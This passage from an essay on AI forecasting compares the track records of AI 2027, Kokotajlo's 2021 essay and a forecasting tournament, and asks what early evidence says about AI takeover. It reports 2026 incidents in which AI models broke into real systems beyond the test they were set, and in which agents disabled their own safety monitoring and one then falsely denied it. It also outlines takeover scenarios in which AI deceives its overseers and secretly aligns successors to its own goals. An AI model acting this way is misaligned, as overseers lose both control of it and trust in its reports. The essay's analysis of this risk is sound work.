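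They still defend a curve that reaches infinity, because an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on task length. That is a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when. Lifland told Filan that one of the method's biggest limitations is how hard it is to set the curve's shape.

The authors also argue that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is assuming something about when AI will be able to do a lawyer's job, even if they never put a number on it. The authors think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, while titotal prefers plans that work under a wide range of forecasts. The two views are compatible, since a plan that works only if AI develops slowly isn't robust either.

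The critique weakens the scenario's dates much more than its outline. Lifland says that the team finished the timeline model late and used it mainly to explain their reasoning, partly because changing the story's dates would have taken so much work. A correction of more than two years shows that the year in the title is unreliable, but it leaves open whether the stages will happen in the order the scenario gives.

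### Forecasters who told no story

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on particular risks, and they could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organizers hoped the two groups would learn from each other and come to agree, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the groups did not. According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

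By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups, however, had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters underestimated them most. Superforecasters had given the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%.

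Those two averages may overstate the experts' accuracy because they leave out advances that didn't happen. Someone who gave every advance on the list a 100% chance would get a perfect score by this measure.

The superforecasters' error on AI progress is a reason to give less weight to their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk from AI, but not to discard it. That estimate also depends on whether advanced AI would try to kill everyone and whether it could, so someone who predicted every test score correctly could still have thought extinction very unlikely.

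In the opinion of its 2025 reviewer, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also underestimated what AI would be able to do, though Kokotajlo expected far more than most people did. *AI 2027* has so far overestimated AI progress, so forecasters can't correct for past mistakes simply by expecting everything to happen sooner.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that allows a closer comparison with *AI 2027*, because its participants also forecast 2025 but gave only numbers. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, and the actual score was 81%. They also expected AI companies to earn about half the revenue they actually did. *AI 2027* also overestimated the test score and underestimated revenue, although its error on revenue was much smaller. On this evidence, writing a story didn't make its forecasts less accurate.

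### Which forecasts people remember

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay became famous because its predictions turned out to be fairly accurate. Suppose ten people had each written a scenario that year, each with an independent 5% chance of doing as well by luck. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 40%. With a hundred people it is over 99%, and readers would hear mostly about the scenarios that succeeded.

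Kokotajlo partly anticipated this problem in 2021, when he challenged future critics of his judgement to produce a scenario of their own from that year that was as detailed as his and more accurate. If very few people wrote one, his success is harder to put down to luck.

*AI 2027* is a better test of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting ability, since hundreds of thousands of people read it before anyone knew how it would turn out. Events so far have followed roughly the course it predicted, but more slowly, which suggests that his earlier success wasn't only luck. But its authors did most of the grading, and even the independent *AI 2027 Tracker* uses their grades as one of its reference points.

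Another prominent forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, has a more mixed record. It predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. In a 2026 scorecard of the same name, the grader considered three of the essay's eight major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two still open and two too early to judge.

### Incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents that resemble steps in takeover scenarios. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt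 at concealment.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reports that one agent then falsely denied doing so (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

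AI systems have now entered computers without permission, interfered with oversight and given a false account of what they did, so sceptics can no longer dismiss those steps as science fiction. In the Sable story and in *AI 2027*, however, the AI takes such steps to serve its own aims, whereas Anthropic's models were trying too hard to finish tasks people had given them. A system like that can do serious damage, but it has no reason to keep gathering power once the task is over.

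None of these incidents matches the later steps. No model secretly trained a successor to share its goals, kept itself running for months against its makers' wishes, or came close to surviving without people to maintain its hardware. Both stories also depend on patience. In *AI 2027*, Lifland explains, the AI systems wait until they are almost certain they can manage without humans, whereas the systems in the 2026 incidents acted carelessly and people found out.

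Disclosed incidents are also a biased sample. Companies can report only what they have noticed, so we learn more about reckless systems than about patient ones.

### From the first stages to the last

Seeing the opening of a takeover story come true should raise a forecast of takeover only slightly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI development will end in takeover. They expect to see rapid automation of coding and some alarming incidents with a probability of 90% if it will, and 75% if it won't. Once they have seen both, their estimate should rise only to:

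(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 23%

A larger increase would require events that are much less likely if no takeover is coming, such as an AI being caught secretly giving its successor its own goals.

The early successes are better evidence that Kokotajlo and his colleagues understand how AI is developing than that they can predict what a superintelligence would do. Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should raise her trust in *AI 2027*, and he answered "not zero, but not infinite". He said that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead than his 2021 essay but passes through more technological changes. The 2021 essay followed AI from predicting text to acting as an agent, and engineers made each of those changes deliberately. *AI 2027* goes on to systems that design their own successors and deceive the people in charge. From that point it predicts the behaviour of planners better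 than its authors, and those predictions can't yet be checked because no such planner has existed.
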